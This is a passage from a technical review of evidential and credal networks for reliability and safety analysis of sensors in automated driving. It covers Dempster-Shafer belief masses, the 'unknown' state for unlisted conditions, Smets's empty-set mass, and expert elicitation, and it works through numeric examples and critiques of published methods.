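If sensor A fails and sensor B is in the state "either", the system fails or works depending on B, so the output is "either". The system works if at least one sensor works. Its masses are 0.0001 on "fails", 0.0024 on "either" and 0.9975 on "works". The belief in a joint failure is 0.0001 and its plausibility is 0.0025.

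This table looks like the one for Dempster's rule, but it combines two sensors instead of two sources of evidence about one sensor. One sensor can fail while the other works, so there is no conflict to discard and Zadeh's problem doesn't arise.

The results match the two runs of the fault tree. Reading every "either" as "works" gives the lower run, and reading it as "fails" gives the upper. Simon, Weber and Iung therefore describe the results as a best-case/worst-case computation in *Modelling epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in Bayesian Network for dependability analysis*. For a tree of AND and OR gates with independent basic events, an evidential network is no more accurate than two runs of an ordinary fault tree program.

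Both methods also show that redundancy increases imprecision. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit is 5 for each sensor and 25 for the pair, and it would be 125 for three redundant sensors.

### Tables that are not gates

The network becomes more useful when causes don't always produce their effects. For example, the two sensors each miss 1% of objects in dry weather and 20% in rain. If the analyst knows only that it rains on 5% to 15% of trips, the weather variable gets masses of 0.05 on "rain", 0.85 on "dry" and 0.10 on "rain or dry".

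Each sensor's table now needs a row for "rain or dry". In that row the miss rate lies between 0.01 and 0.2, so the analyst enters 0.01 on "misses", 0.80 on "detects" and 0.19 on "either". The network gives a double miss a belief of 0.0021 and a plausibility of 0.0061. An ordinary Bayesian network gives the same limits if the analyst runs it twice, with rain on 5% and then on 15% of trips, but the evidential network finds both in one run. It also finds the range of 0.004 to 0.045 for needless emergency stops, and the analyst does not have to work out which limits to pair.

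*System safety assessment under epistemic uncertainty* (Khakzad, 2019) fills in such rows the same way for a frame that carries a heavy load. Two experts disagreed about whether its two bars were steel, iron or aluminium alloy. When the load is between 180 and 205 kilonewtons, one of the bars fails with probability 0.053 if it is steel and 0.157 if it is alloy. The row for "steel or alloy" therefore gives failure a belief of 0.053 and a plausibility of 0.157. Over all loads and materials, the network gives the frame a failure probability between 0.32 and 0.36.

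In *Imprecise reliability by evidential networks*, Simon and Weber (2009) allowed component failure probabilities in the network to be single numbers, intervals or fuzzy numbers. For a fuzzy number, the program runs the network once for each level of membership.

Simon and colleagues used this method to analyse an industrial safety system with three pressure sensors, a logic unit and several valves. The uncertain inputs were the proportions of failures that redundant parts share, about 3% to 8% for the sensors and 8% to 13% for the valves. The calculated probability that the system fails when needed ranged from below to above 0.0001, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, the most demanding safety integrity level for industrial equipment. A single best estimate would have put the system in one class without showing this uncertainty.

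### Reasoning backwards from a failure

The program can also run backwards with masses, from an observed effect to its causes. These results need much more caution than the forward ones, because the program treats "fails" and "either" as mutually exclusive states. In evidence theory they overlap, since "either" includes the possibility of failure. If a mechanic finds that a sensor with masses of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04 is not working, evidence theory moves the 0.04 from "either" to "fails", but software for Bayesian networks has no rule for doing this.

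In an example with invented numbers, a warning system needs both its camera and its radar to work. The camera is well tested and fails with probability 0.01. The radar is new, and its failure probability is between 0.001 and 0.1, so it has masses of 0.001 on "fails", 0.9 on "works" and 0.099 on "either". Suppose the system fails and a mechanic wants to know which part to replace.

| Method | Camera has failed | Radar has failed |
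|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network software, system set to "fails" | 0.910 | 0.091 to 0.181 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.092 | 0.908 to 0.917 |
| Bayes' rule, for every radar failure probability from 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.092 to 0.910 | 0.091 to 0.917 |

When the mechanic sets the system to "fails", the software's result is that the radar probably works, while Dempster's rule implies that it probably failed. The evidence supports neither conclusion. The results differ mainly because of one combination, a working camera with a radar in the state "either", which has a mass of 0.99 × 0.099 ≈ 0.098 and puts the system in the state "either" too. The software discards this combination, as if every doubtful radar worked. Dempster's rule keeps it and counts the radar as failed, which amounts to assuming that every doubtful radar is broken. The two results lie at opposite ends of the range that Bayes' rule gives,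 and both methods give the camera a single precise figure that the evidence doesn't justify.

Khakzad argues that the software can update masses reliably because it avoids Dempster's rule. To test this, he used a system that fails if either of its two components, X and Y, fails. X fails with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and Y with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. He drew 1,000 random pairs of probabilities from these ranges and applied the ordinary formulas to each pair.

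| | Evidential network | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| System fails | 0.64 to 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| X has failed, given that the system has | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Y has failed, given that the system has | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.79 |

Khakzad calls this good agreement, which is fair for the forward calculation. But in the backward calculation, the network's interval for X is only a third as wide as the range of the random draws, and its lower limit is 0.10 too high. Dempster's rule does no better, giving 0.55 to 0.625 for X. The discrepancy looks modest only because the example has high failure probabilities and small gaps between the limits. It is enormous in the warning system, where failures are rare and one part is poorly known.

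The loaded frame example has the same weakness. Khakzad updates his beliefs about the materials after the frame survives a load of 190 kilonewtons. One bar had a mass of 0.1 on "iron or alloy", which should now support alloy because an iron bar would have broken. But the table puts no mass on certain survival in the "iron or alloy" row, so the software drops the 0.1. The software gives alloy a probability between 0.48 and 0.64, whereas Bayes' rule applied to the experts' original ranges gives an upper limit of about 0.69.

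To diagnose a fault from imprecise inputs, an analyst should go back to ordinary probabilities. This is easy with an OR gate, because a component is most suspect when its own failure probability is at its upper limit and the others are at their lower limits. Two runs of an ordinary Bayesian network, one with these limits and one with them reversed, give the correct range for each component.

### The size of the tables

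Evidential networks also need larger tables. A variable with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets that can receive mass, and a table has a row for every combination of its parents' sets:

| Parents | Rows in a Bayesian network | Rows in an evidential network |
|---|---|---|
| Three, with two states each | 8 | 27 |
| Three, with three states each | 27 | 343 |
| Five, with three states each | 243 | 16,807 |
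| Ten, with two states each | 1,024 | 59,049 |

The rows also get longer. If the child variable has three states too, each row holds seven masses instead of the three probabilities in a Bayesian network. With three parents of three states each, the table grows from 81 numbers to 2,401.

The analyst doesn't have to estimate all of these. The program can fill in the table for a logic gate. When the effect has two states, such as "misses" and "detects", it can also derive the rows for uncertain parents from the rows for certain ones, as in the "rain or dry" row. For such an effect with three parents that have three states each, the analyst estimates 27 intervals and the program fills in the other 316 rows. If the effect has three or more states, this derivation can produce negative masses, which evidence theory doesn't allow.

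Another saving is to leave out unneeded sets. Khakzad proposes a way to turn two experts' estimates into masses using only single states and pairs of states. Suppose one expert gives three states probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each state's own mass is the lower of its two probabilities, which gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. From the first expert to the second, the first state gains 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the second state and 0.1 from the third. So 0.2 goes on the pair "first or second" and 0.1 on "first or third". With ten states, this approach uses at most 55 sets instead of 1,023. However, it can't represent an expert who has no idea which of three states is right, since that requires a mass on all three together.

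*The Belief Noisy-OR Model Applied to Network Reliability Analysis* adapts the noisy gate to belief masses. The analyst gives one interval for each cause, so ten causes need ten intervals instead of a table with 59,049 rows. As with ordinary noisy gates, the causes must act independently. The calculations also depend on how a program passes masses between variables. *Comparing Evidential Graphical Models for Imprecise Reliability* (Laâmari, Ben Yaghlane and Simon, 2010) compares two evidential networks by how they pass masses and by the structure of their graphs.

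### Credal networks

A credal network represents imprecise probabilities without belief masses. It has the same variables and arrows as a Bayesian network, but each row of a probability table holds a set of distributions instead of one. The program answers a query by finding the lowest and highest probabilities that any choice from these sets can produce. For the failed warning system, it would give the values in the bottom row of the table, 0.092 to 0.910 for the camera and 0.091 to 0.917 for the radar.

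This search can take a lot of computation. A yes/no network with 20 imprecise entries, each with a lower and an upper limit, has 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of limits to consider. Practical programs use shortcuts, which don't always give the same results. *Tackling uncertainty in security assessment of critical infrastructures* (Misuri, Khakzad and colleagues, 2018) compares evidence theory with credal sets for judging how vulnerable facilities are to attack. According to Khakzad, two credal network programs in the study gave different results after an update, and one program's results fitted the evidence better.

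Khakzad also objects that credal networks can produce intervals too wide to be informative, which is partly why he prefers the evidential network. The objection is fair if a decision has to follow, since a mechanic can't do much with "between 9% and 91%". But that range is what the evidence supports, and the mechanic can see from it that the next step is to test the radar. Relying on the software's 0.910, the mechanic would have replaced the camera.

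The same issue arises for dependent failures in a comparison by Aguirre and colleagues. Their system has two redundant components and fails only if both fail. Component 1 fails with a probability between 0.30 and 0.35, and component 2 with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. If the failures are independent, belief functions and interval probabilities both give a system failure probability between 0.015 and 0.0525. Aguirre and colleagues then add a dependency factor to the formulas, the share of component 2's failures that also bring down component 1.

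If that factor is 1, component 1 always fails when component 2 does. The system then fails whenever component 2 fails, and its failure probability must lie between 0.05 and 0.15. The interval-probability formula gives exactly this range. The belief-function formula gives 0.018 to 0.054, so its lower limit is well below the lowest possible failure probability of component 2.

Dempster's rule again causes this. If component 1 works, then component 2 can't have failed, so the rule treats the mass on "component 1 works" as evidence about component 2 and discards the conflict. That doesn't make sense for a failure rate, which isn't evidence about what happened on a particular day, though it would for an inspection report that component 1 was probably working. Aguirre and colleagues count it as an advantage that the belief-function model uses the data on component 1, which the interval calculation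 ignores. The model's interval is narrower, but an engineer who relied on it could understate the risk of a common cause almost threefold.

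## Representing what the model leaves out: the "unknown" state

An evidential network can handle imprecise numbers, but only for states that the analyst has listed, so fog receives no mass if the weather variable omits it. Gansch and Adee therefore add a state called "unknown", which stands for everything missing from the list.

### The camera example

Gansch and Adee imagine a camera whose software sorts objects into cars and pedestrians, because its developers assumed it would encounter nothing else. Their network has two variables, the true object and the camera's output, with an arrow from the first to the second. The true object is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3, and "unknown" with probability 0.1. The analysts include the unknown state because they believe there are other objects that the software has no category for.

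The conditional table gives the belief masses of the output for each true object:

| True object | Car | Pedestrian | Car or pedestrian | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (0.6) | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian (0.3) | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The "car or pedestrian" column expresses the analysts' doubt about how well the software works, and the camera never outputs that label. For 5% of cars, the analysts expect the camera to output either "car" or "pedestrian" but can't tell which. So the column represents epistemic uncertainty, the "unknown" row ontological uncertainty, and the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 aleatory uncertainty.

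To get the output masses, the analyst multiplies each row by the probability of its object and adds up the columns:

- Car: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5415
- Pedestrian: 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.273
- Car or pedestrian: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065
- None: 0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.1105

The camera therefore outputs "car" with a probability between 0.5415 and 0.6065, and "pedestrian" with a probability between 0.273 and 0.338.

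These masses sum to 0.99 instead of 1 because the printed "unknown" row sums to only 0.9. The simplest correction is to change that row's 0.7 to 0.8, which raises "none" to 0.1205 and leaves the other results unchanged. If the missing 0.1 instead belongs under "car or pedestrian", the upper limit for "car" becomes 0.6165.

"None" is also ambiguous for an unknown object. The camera might report an obstacle that is neither a car nor a pedestrian, or it might report nothing. The vehicle could brake in the first case and would drive on in the second, so a real analysis would need a separate column for each.

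In evidence theory, the zero under "car" in the "unknown" row is only a lower limit on how often the camera calls an unknown object a car. The 0.2 under "car or pedestrian" allows a rate of up to 20%. But if the analyst sets the output to "car" in software for Bayesian networks, the program treats the zero as an exact probability, multiplies it by the prior probability of 0.1, and rules out an unknown object completely. The table allows the probability of an unknown object to be as high as 0.02 / 0.5615, or about 3.6%.

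A confident wrong label is a realistic failure. Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* that neural networks for labelling images can recognise only a predefined set of classes and fail on unknown objects. Hammam (2026) warns in a doctoral dissertation that the networks in automated vehicles can be overconfident and wrong in unfamiliar situations, and that the errors can spread to the path-planning software. An analyst who took the network's answer literally would trust every "car" label, including the wrong ones.

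### What the extra state is good for

Reasoning backwards from "none" to the object's true state is safe, because that output doesn't overlap with any of the others. With the corrected 0.8, the probability that an object labelled "none" is unknown is 0.08 / 0.1205, or about 66%. If a second camera with the same software also outputs "none", and the two cameras make their errors independently for any given object, the probability rises to 97%.

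If the analyst had left out the unknown state and scaled the others up to 2/3 for cars and 1/3 for pedestrians, even a hundred "none" outputs from the camera would not change those probabilities, because it outputs "none" equally often for both. Leaving out the unknown state gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. I think the best argument for including it is that the network can then show when an object doesn't fit the other states.

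The unknown state also changes how much a second camera appears to help. One camera outputs "none" with probability 0.1205, and multiplying gives 0.0145 for two. But an unknown object tends to defeat both cameras at once. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.045² + 0.1 × 0.8² ≈ 0.066

which is more than four times as high. If the second sensor is instead a radar that overlooks 10% of objects of any kind, the chance that neither sensor identifies or reports the object is about 0.012. Gansch and Adee mention in passing that their method can show the value of redundant sensors with different weaknesses, and these (invented) radar numbers are an example.

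The "unknown" state also helps developers choose what to work on next. Suppose further testing removes the doubt about cars and pedestrians by showing that the doubtful 5% are correct labels. The mass on "car or pedestrian" falls from 0.065 to 0.02, but "none" stays at 0.1205. Suppose instead that the developers discover that half of the unknown objects are cyclists, and train the software to recognise cyclists as well as it recognises cars. "None" then falls to 0.083, which more testing of the existing categories could not have achieved.

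The mass of 0.065 on "car or pedestrian" is supposed to represent epistemic uncertainty, but 0.02 of it comes from unknown objects. The output masses alone would not have shown this, so the analyst has to go back to the "unknown" row to see it.

### The extended evidential network

Adee and his colleagues proposed the extended evidential network in 2020 to keep the kinds of uncertainty apart in the result too. Adee explains in his thesis that an ordinary plausibility doesn't show whether the gap above the belief is epistemic or ontological. The extended network adds a state u to the frame of discernment, for any state that nobody considered during design or analysis. It then sorts the sets of states that can receive mass:

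- Single named states, which count as free of uncertainty
- E, the epistemic sets, which contain two or more named states and not u
- O, the ontological set, which contains only u
- EO, the mixed sets, which contain u and at least one named state

With two named states, "detect" and "no detect", there are seven sets. Two consist of a single named state, one is in E, one is in O, and three are in EO.

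Each named state B then has one belief and three plausibilities:

plE(B) = Bel(B) + Σ m(A), over all sets A in E that contain B

plO(B) = Bel(B) + Σ m(A), over all sets A in O that contain B

plEO(B) = Bel(B) + Σ m(A), over all sets A in EO that contain B

The gaps between the belief and the epistemic, ontological and mixed measures are meant to guide the engineer. A large epistemic gap calls for refining the model, for example by improving its parameters. A large ontological gap calls for changing the model itself, which Adee names rediscovery. A large mixed gap may call for both.

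Adee illustrates this with a small network for a lidar that is designed to detect only cars. All of its numbers are expert opinion. Reflections are present 60% of the time, and occlusion is low, medium or high with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Both influence the lidar's performance, which is high 32.2% of the time, medium 35.6% and low 32.2%. Performance in turn determines the masses for detecting a car:

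- Detect: 0.400
- No detect: 0.116
- Unknown: 0.116
- Detect or no detect: 0.168
- Detect, no detect or unknown: 0.200

The belief in detection is 0.40. Adding the 0.168 gives an epistemic plausibility of 0.568, and adding the 0.200 gives a mixed plausibility of 0.60. The ontological plausibility is 0.40, the same as the belief. Adee also gives the results for low and high performance. The last column below is the ordinary plausibility, which he doesn't list:

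| Lidar performance | Belief | Epistemic | Ontological | Mixed | Ordinary plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.40 | 0.568 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.768 |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The epistemic gap is 0.20 when the lidar performs badly and 0.10 when it performs well. Adee concludes that the experts know less about detection at low performance, and that engineers should gather more evidence about that case. This is a sensible use of the method, but an ordinary evidential network without the unknown state u would have shown the same gap.

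The ontological column equals the belief column for any network and any numbers. The only set in O is {u}, which contains no named state, so the sum in the formula for plO is zero. Applying the formula to u itself would count the same mass twice. The useful figure is the 0.116 on "unknown", which the analyst can read directly from the output.

None of the three plausibilities is an upper limit on the probability of detection either. The 0.568 leaves out the mixed sets, and the 0.60 leaves out the epistemic one. The masses imply an upper limit of 0.40 + 0.168 + 0.200 = 0.768. Splitting the gap into parts can explain where it comes from, but an engineer who reported 0.60 as the best case would be wrong.

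A more basic problem is that u has nothing to represent for a lidar, which either detects a car or doesn't. In the camera example, "unknown" is a type of object, and the world does contain objects that aren't cars or pedestrians. Adding u to the lidar's outcomes makes the upper limit for a missed car too low, which is an error on the unsafe side. The ordinary plausibility of a miss is 0.116 + 0.168 + 0.200 = 0.484. But the lidar may well miss the car if something unforeseen happens, so the 0.116 on "unknown" should count as "detect or no detect", which raises the upper limit to 0.60.

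An analyst can avoid this by adding the unknown state only to variables whose lists of states may be incomplete, such as weather and object type. Yes/no outcomes should keep two states, and the analyst should assign any ignorance about them to "either".

Outside Bosch, Patel and Jung (2025) describe the extended network in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, but they don't use it in their own analysis, which considers a lidar on a foggy country road with a cyclist ahead and a truck approaching. They distinguish only aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and their frame has four outcomes: the lidar detects a cyclist, detects a truck, misses an object that is there, or detects an object that isn't. A deer that the software labels as a cyclist fits none of the four, since the lidar has detected a real object that is neither a cyclist nor a truck.

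### Can anyone put a number on the unknown?

If ontological uncertainty means complete ignorance, it is odd to write "unknown: 0.1" in a table. The analyst knows that the list of states has a gap and has estimated its size, which makes the uncertainty epistemic by Gansch and Adee's definitions. The estimate also seems to have no basis.

Adee concedes much of this. He writes that the ontological values rest purely on expert guesses, and that if an algorithm could calculate them, they would become epistemic by definition. He also points out that test data generally have no "unknown" label to learn from.

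Gansch and Adee's wording suggests a reasonable reply. They describe the ontological uncertainty in the camera example as "objects not included in the perception model". That model belongs to the camera, and the analysts use a different one. The camera's software has no category for a kangaroo, whatever the analysts write down. For the analysts, the kangaroo falls into a known gap. The label "ontological" is therefore accurate for the system under analysis, though not for the people who analyse it. The table still omits anything the analysts themselves have overlooked.

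The guess can still be useful. In the earlier fog example, a model with only dry weather and rain gives a probability of 0.0041 that two sensors both miss an object, while the true figure is 0.0066. Suppose the analyst had reserved a probability of 0.01 for unknown weather and, knowing nothing about it, had let each sensor's miss rate there be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of a double miss would then lie between 0.0040 and 0.0140, which includes the true figure. If the analyst had reserved only 0.001, the range would be 0.0041 to 0.0051, which is too low.

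In this example, the "unknown" state protects against fog only if its guessed probability is at least 0.0025. The upper limit on the probability of a double miss can't be lower than that guess, so an engineer who has to show that double misses occur less than once in 100,000 encounters would need to argue that unforeseen weather is rarer than that. It is hard to imagine what the argument would be.

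The diagnosis in the camera example is just as sensitive. If unknown objects make up 1% of encounters instead of 10%, the probability that an object labelled "none" is unknown falls from 66% to 15%. If they make up 30%, it rises to 88%.

One way to avoid relying on the guess is to run the calculation in reverse. If the design can tolerate a double miss rate of 0.01, the reserved share for unknown weather can be at most about 0.006. The engineer then has to judge whether unforeseen weather could plausibly occur on more than 0.6% of trips, which is easier to discuss than a bare guess. (Test data can also say something about how much remains unseen, though only about conditions like those of the tests.)

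The unknown state only covers missing values of variables already in the network. It can represent fog as an unlisted value of a weather variable, but it can't represent a variable missing from the network, such as dirt on the lens, or a missing arrow between two variables. The third planet in Gansch and Adee's own illustration would also be a new variable, because it is a new body. The leak in a noisy gate comes closer to covering unlisted causes.

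The method also has no rule for revising the probabilities after an unforeseen discovery. Suppose that cars in the field encounter kangaroos, and the analyst adds "kangaroo" as a state with probability 0.01. Taking that 0.01 from the 0.1 assigned to "unknown" leaves 0.09. But the discovery might equally show that the original list of states was less complete than anyone thought, in which case the probability of "unknown" should increase.

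### Doubts about sorting uncertainties

The argument over whether a gap is ontological or epistemic resembles a long-standing disagreement among engineers about how to tell epistemic uncertainty from aleatory. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) make the answer depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. For example, the camera's 4.5% "none" rate for cars looks like chance until an analyst notices that most of these errors occur when the sun is low. Adding the sun's position to the network then makes part of the randomness predictable.

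By this test, ontological uncertainty is a kind of epistemic uncertainty, because adding a category for kangaroos refines the model. Denœux likewise counts uncertainty about a case far from a classifier's training data as epistemic. Gansch and Adee would probably call it ontological if the classifier had no category for the case.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still find the sorting useful because it shows which uncertainties engineers can reduce, and Gansch and Adee defend their third category in the same way. The sorting also affects the arithmetic, because epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent. Suppose two identical sensors share a miss rate that is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05. An analyst who treats the rate as random for each sensor separately uses the average of 0.03 and gets 0.0009 for the probability of a double miss. But the sensors have the same rate, so the correct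 probability is (0.0001 + 0.0025) / 2 = 0.0013, which is 44% higher.

A common way to keep epistemic uncertainty separate from chance is a simulation with two loops. The outer loop draws a value for each epistemic quantity, and the inner loop simulates chance events with those values held fixed. In the sensor example, the outer loop would draw the miss rate, and the results would show both possible double-miss rates, 0.0001 and 0.0025. PNNL, a US national laboratory, used this method in a study of cracking welds. It wanted to test whether a study's insights still hold when analysts move uncertainties from one category to the other.

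Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, insist on separating randomness from missing knowledge, because blending the two can bias the analysis and mislead readers. They admit that the two are still hard to tell apart while building a model. In one of their examples, a structure has an average strength of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and carries an average load of 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the structure fails with probability 0.0027. If engineers know only that the average strength is between 45 and 55, the same formula gives a range from about 0.0006 to 0.010. The width of that range comes from missing knowledge about the average strength, while each value within it reflects the randomness of strength and load.

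Machine learning researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" even less consistently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that they use "aleatoric" for several quantities that need not be equal, including the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes conflicting schools of thought about what epistemic uncertainty is.

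Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty in terms of a decision. Suppose that hitting an object carries a loss of 100, stopping needlessly carries a loss of 1, and there is a 0.5% chance that an object is ahead. Driving on has an expected loss of 0.5 and stopping has one of 0.995, so driving on is the better choice, and its expected loss of 0.5 is the uncertainty. All of it is reducible if another scan could settle whether the object is there; otherwise, part of it would remain.

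This approach has a practical advantage for unknown objects. If the car should stop for either a kangaroo or a fallen fridge, the analyst doesn't need to specify which one is on the road. But the expected cost depends on the beliefs in the model. The researchers stress that an action can be optimal given someone's beliefs even when those beliefs don't match reality. A danger missing from the model adds nothing to the expected cost, so this approach doesn't replace the unknown state.

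### Leaving mass on the empty set

Philippe Smets's version of evidence theory, the transferable belief model, can represent an incomplete list of states without adding a state to it. The model keeps the conflict that Dempster's rule discards and assigns it to the empty set, which contains no answers. *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013), a paper from the early 1990s that later went online, traces the idea to a conversation Smets had with Zadeh and Yager in 1980. In Zadeh's example of the two doctors, the empty set keeps 0.9999 of the belief, so the disagreement stays visible.

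Suppose a kangaroo stands in front of an autonomous car whose frame of discernment contains only "car" and "pedestrian". The camera detects something large and assigns a belief mass of 0.9 to "car" and 0.1 to "either". A heat sensor detects a warm body and assigns 0.95 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "either".

| Result | Dempster's rule | Smets |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.310 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.655 | 0.095 |
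| Car or pedestrian | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| Empty set | 0 | 0.855 |

With Dempster's rule the object is probably a pedestrian. With Smets's rule, the two sensors' evidence barely supports anything on the list.

An unknown state can produce the same result if the analyst words the evidence more carefully. The camera's evidence shows that the object looks like a car, so it supports "car or unknown". The heat sensor's evidence supports "pedestrian or unknown". The only answer common to both is "unknown", which receives 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The mixed sets in the extended evidential network make this possible, and the figure for "unknown" comes from sensor measurements instead of a guess.

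Smets's account of the empty set fits the main objection to Adee's numbers. Smets argues that people can list only the possibilities they think of, so they can't express a belief about the others. They implicitly assume that the list includes the truth. If it doesn't, the contradiction may show up later as mass on the empty set, which corresponds to the belief that the missing possibilities would have received.

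The assumption also affects updating. *About Updating* (2013) compares the rule for an open world, where the list may be incomplete, with the rule for a closed world, where the list is complete. If all the evidence supports "car" and the analyst then learns that the object can't be a car, the closed-world rule would require dividing by zero, while the open-world rule moves all the mass to the empty set.

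Smets acknowledges that mass on the empty set has other causes, such as unreliable evidence, so the 0.855 might mean that the camera is broken. An engineer would have to check the sensors before concluding that the list is incomplete. An incomplete list can also go undetected. If both sensors take an e-scooter rider for a pedestrian, they agree, and the empty set receives no mass.

*The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) treats belief as a single number that doesn't depend on an underlying probability, so the masses in this model aren't limits on one. An engineer therefore can't report the 0.855 as the share of encounters that involve unlisted objects.

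Smets's method is also of limited use for safety analysis at the design stage. It assigns mass to the empty set when sources disagree about the same object. An evidential network that runs forward from causes to effects has no such disagreement, so the mass on the empty set stays at zero however many objects the designers forgot. The method is more useful in the car itself, where several sensors observe the same road, or in a review of recorded drives, where engineers can look for moments of high conflict.

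## Where the numbers come from: expert judgement, test data and published trials

Test data rarely cover every entry in an evidential network's tables, so analysts usually begin by asking people who know the system.

### Asking experts

Experts often answer a different question from the one the analyst meant. In a medical example from *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009), experts can say how likely throat cancer is in a smoker, but for a non-smoker most give the figure for the whole population, because they don't regard "non-smoker" as information.

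An engineer can make the same mistake about rain. In the earlier example, each sensor misses 1% of objects in dry weather and 20% in rain, which comes to 2.9% overall if it rains on 10% of trips. An expert who gives 2.9% as the dry-weather rate raises the calculated overall rate to 0.9 × 0.029 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.046. The paper's advice is to ask about one condition at a time and to favour overall probabilities. The analyst can then calculate the dry-weather rate as (0.029 − 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.01. If the expert had put the miss rate in rain at 30%, the calculated dry-weather rate would be negative, which would show that the expert's estimates contradict each other.

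Many experts are also reluctant to give numbers. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, describe building a network for cancer treatment, where the existing ways of asking worked badly. They instead gave the doctors written questions and a scale labelled with both words and numbers, on which to mark their answers. This produced many probabilities quickly, but the speed is not evidence that they were accurate.

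Druzdzel (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, proposes accepting whatever the expert is willing to state. The expert might say only that a sensor misses more objects in rain than in dry weather, and that it misses between 10% and 30% in rain. The method turns such statements into inequalities and derives a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the possible probabilities. An analyst can therefore record vague knowledge without using belief masses.

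### Shortcuts for large tables

Even a willing expert can tire of estimating so many probabilities. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* gives the example of a variable with three parents that have five states each, for which the expert would have to describe 5³ = 125 situations. The paper calculates the probabilities for most of these with a weighted sum. The expert describes only combinations of conditions that naturally go together, and gives each parent a weight. Suppose occlusion has a weight of 0.7 and rain a weight of 0.3. If the sensor misses 30% of objects in a typical scene with heavy occlusion, and 5% in a typical scene without rain, the estimated miss rate for heavy occlusion without rain is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.225.

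*Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, by Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero, presents a method that further reduces the number of questions experts must answer. It works for variables whose states have an order, such as low, medium and high. The analyst divides a scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, one for each state, so "low" covers the first third. The child variable then follows a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, whose centre is a weighted average of the parents' positions.

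Suppose a camera's performance depends on visibility and lens cleanliness, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. Visibility is low and the lens is very clean, so their values are 1/6 and 5/6, the midpoints of the bottom and top thirds of the scale. The centre of the curve is 3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 1/3. With a spread of 0.2, the probabilities of low, medium and high performance are 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05. For five parents with three states each, the expert gives five weights and one spread instead of the 486 separate numbers a full table would need.

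Both shortcuts would miss some dangerous combinations of conditions in automated driving, because a weighted average of two mild conditions can't be severe. For example, light fog and a low sun might each make a camera miss 5% of pedestrians, but together make it miss 60%. SOTIF analysis is meant to find exactly this sort of triggering condition. Ranked nodes also can't include "unknown", because it has no place on a scale from low to high.

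Researchers are still comparing methods for building conditional probability tables. *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* evaluates five of them, including ranked nodes, for human reliability analysis. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) compares ranked nodes with weighted sums in a software organisation.

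### Lidar data and a missing condition

For the main case study in his thesis, Adee switched from experts' belief masses to ordinary probabilities learned from data. The largest test on real driving data from the Bosch work therefore used causal Bayesian networks without belief masses.

The test car carried four lidars on its roof, and a neural network used their signals to detect other cars. Most of the driving was on European motorways. The thesis gives the size of the data set as roughly 20,000 labelled instances in one place, and in another as 199,645 data points from highways and 863 from urban roads.

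Two lidar experts and two safety researchers drew the first network. In it, whether the lidar misses a car depends on occlusion, reflections, and truncation (whether the car is partly outside the sensor's field of view). Reflections depend on the lighting and the road surface, both of which depend on the weather. Adee divided the surroundings of the test car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and filled in a separate set of tables for each cell by counting cases in the data. As expected, the lidars missed largely hidden cars much more often than fully visible ones. Rain made only a slight difference, perhaps because the data contained only light rain.

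He also wanted to show how far to trust each result, and chose a measure called positive pointwise mutual information. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))], with negative values set to zero

Adee treats a low value as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty. That seems mistaken, because the formula measures how strongly two things are associated, regardless of the amount of data. If reflections had no effect, the value would be near zero even with a million observations. In a cell with ten cars, where one is hidden and the lidars miss only that one, the value is log₂(0.1 / 0.01) ≈ 3.3, which would suggest strong confidence although it depends on a single car.

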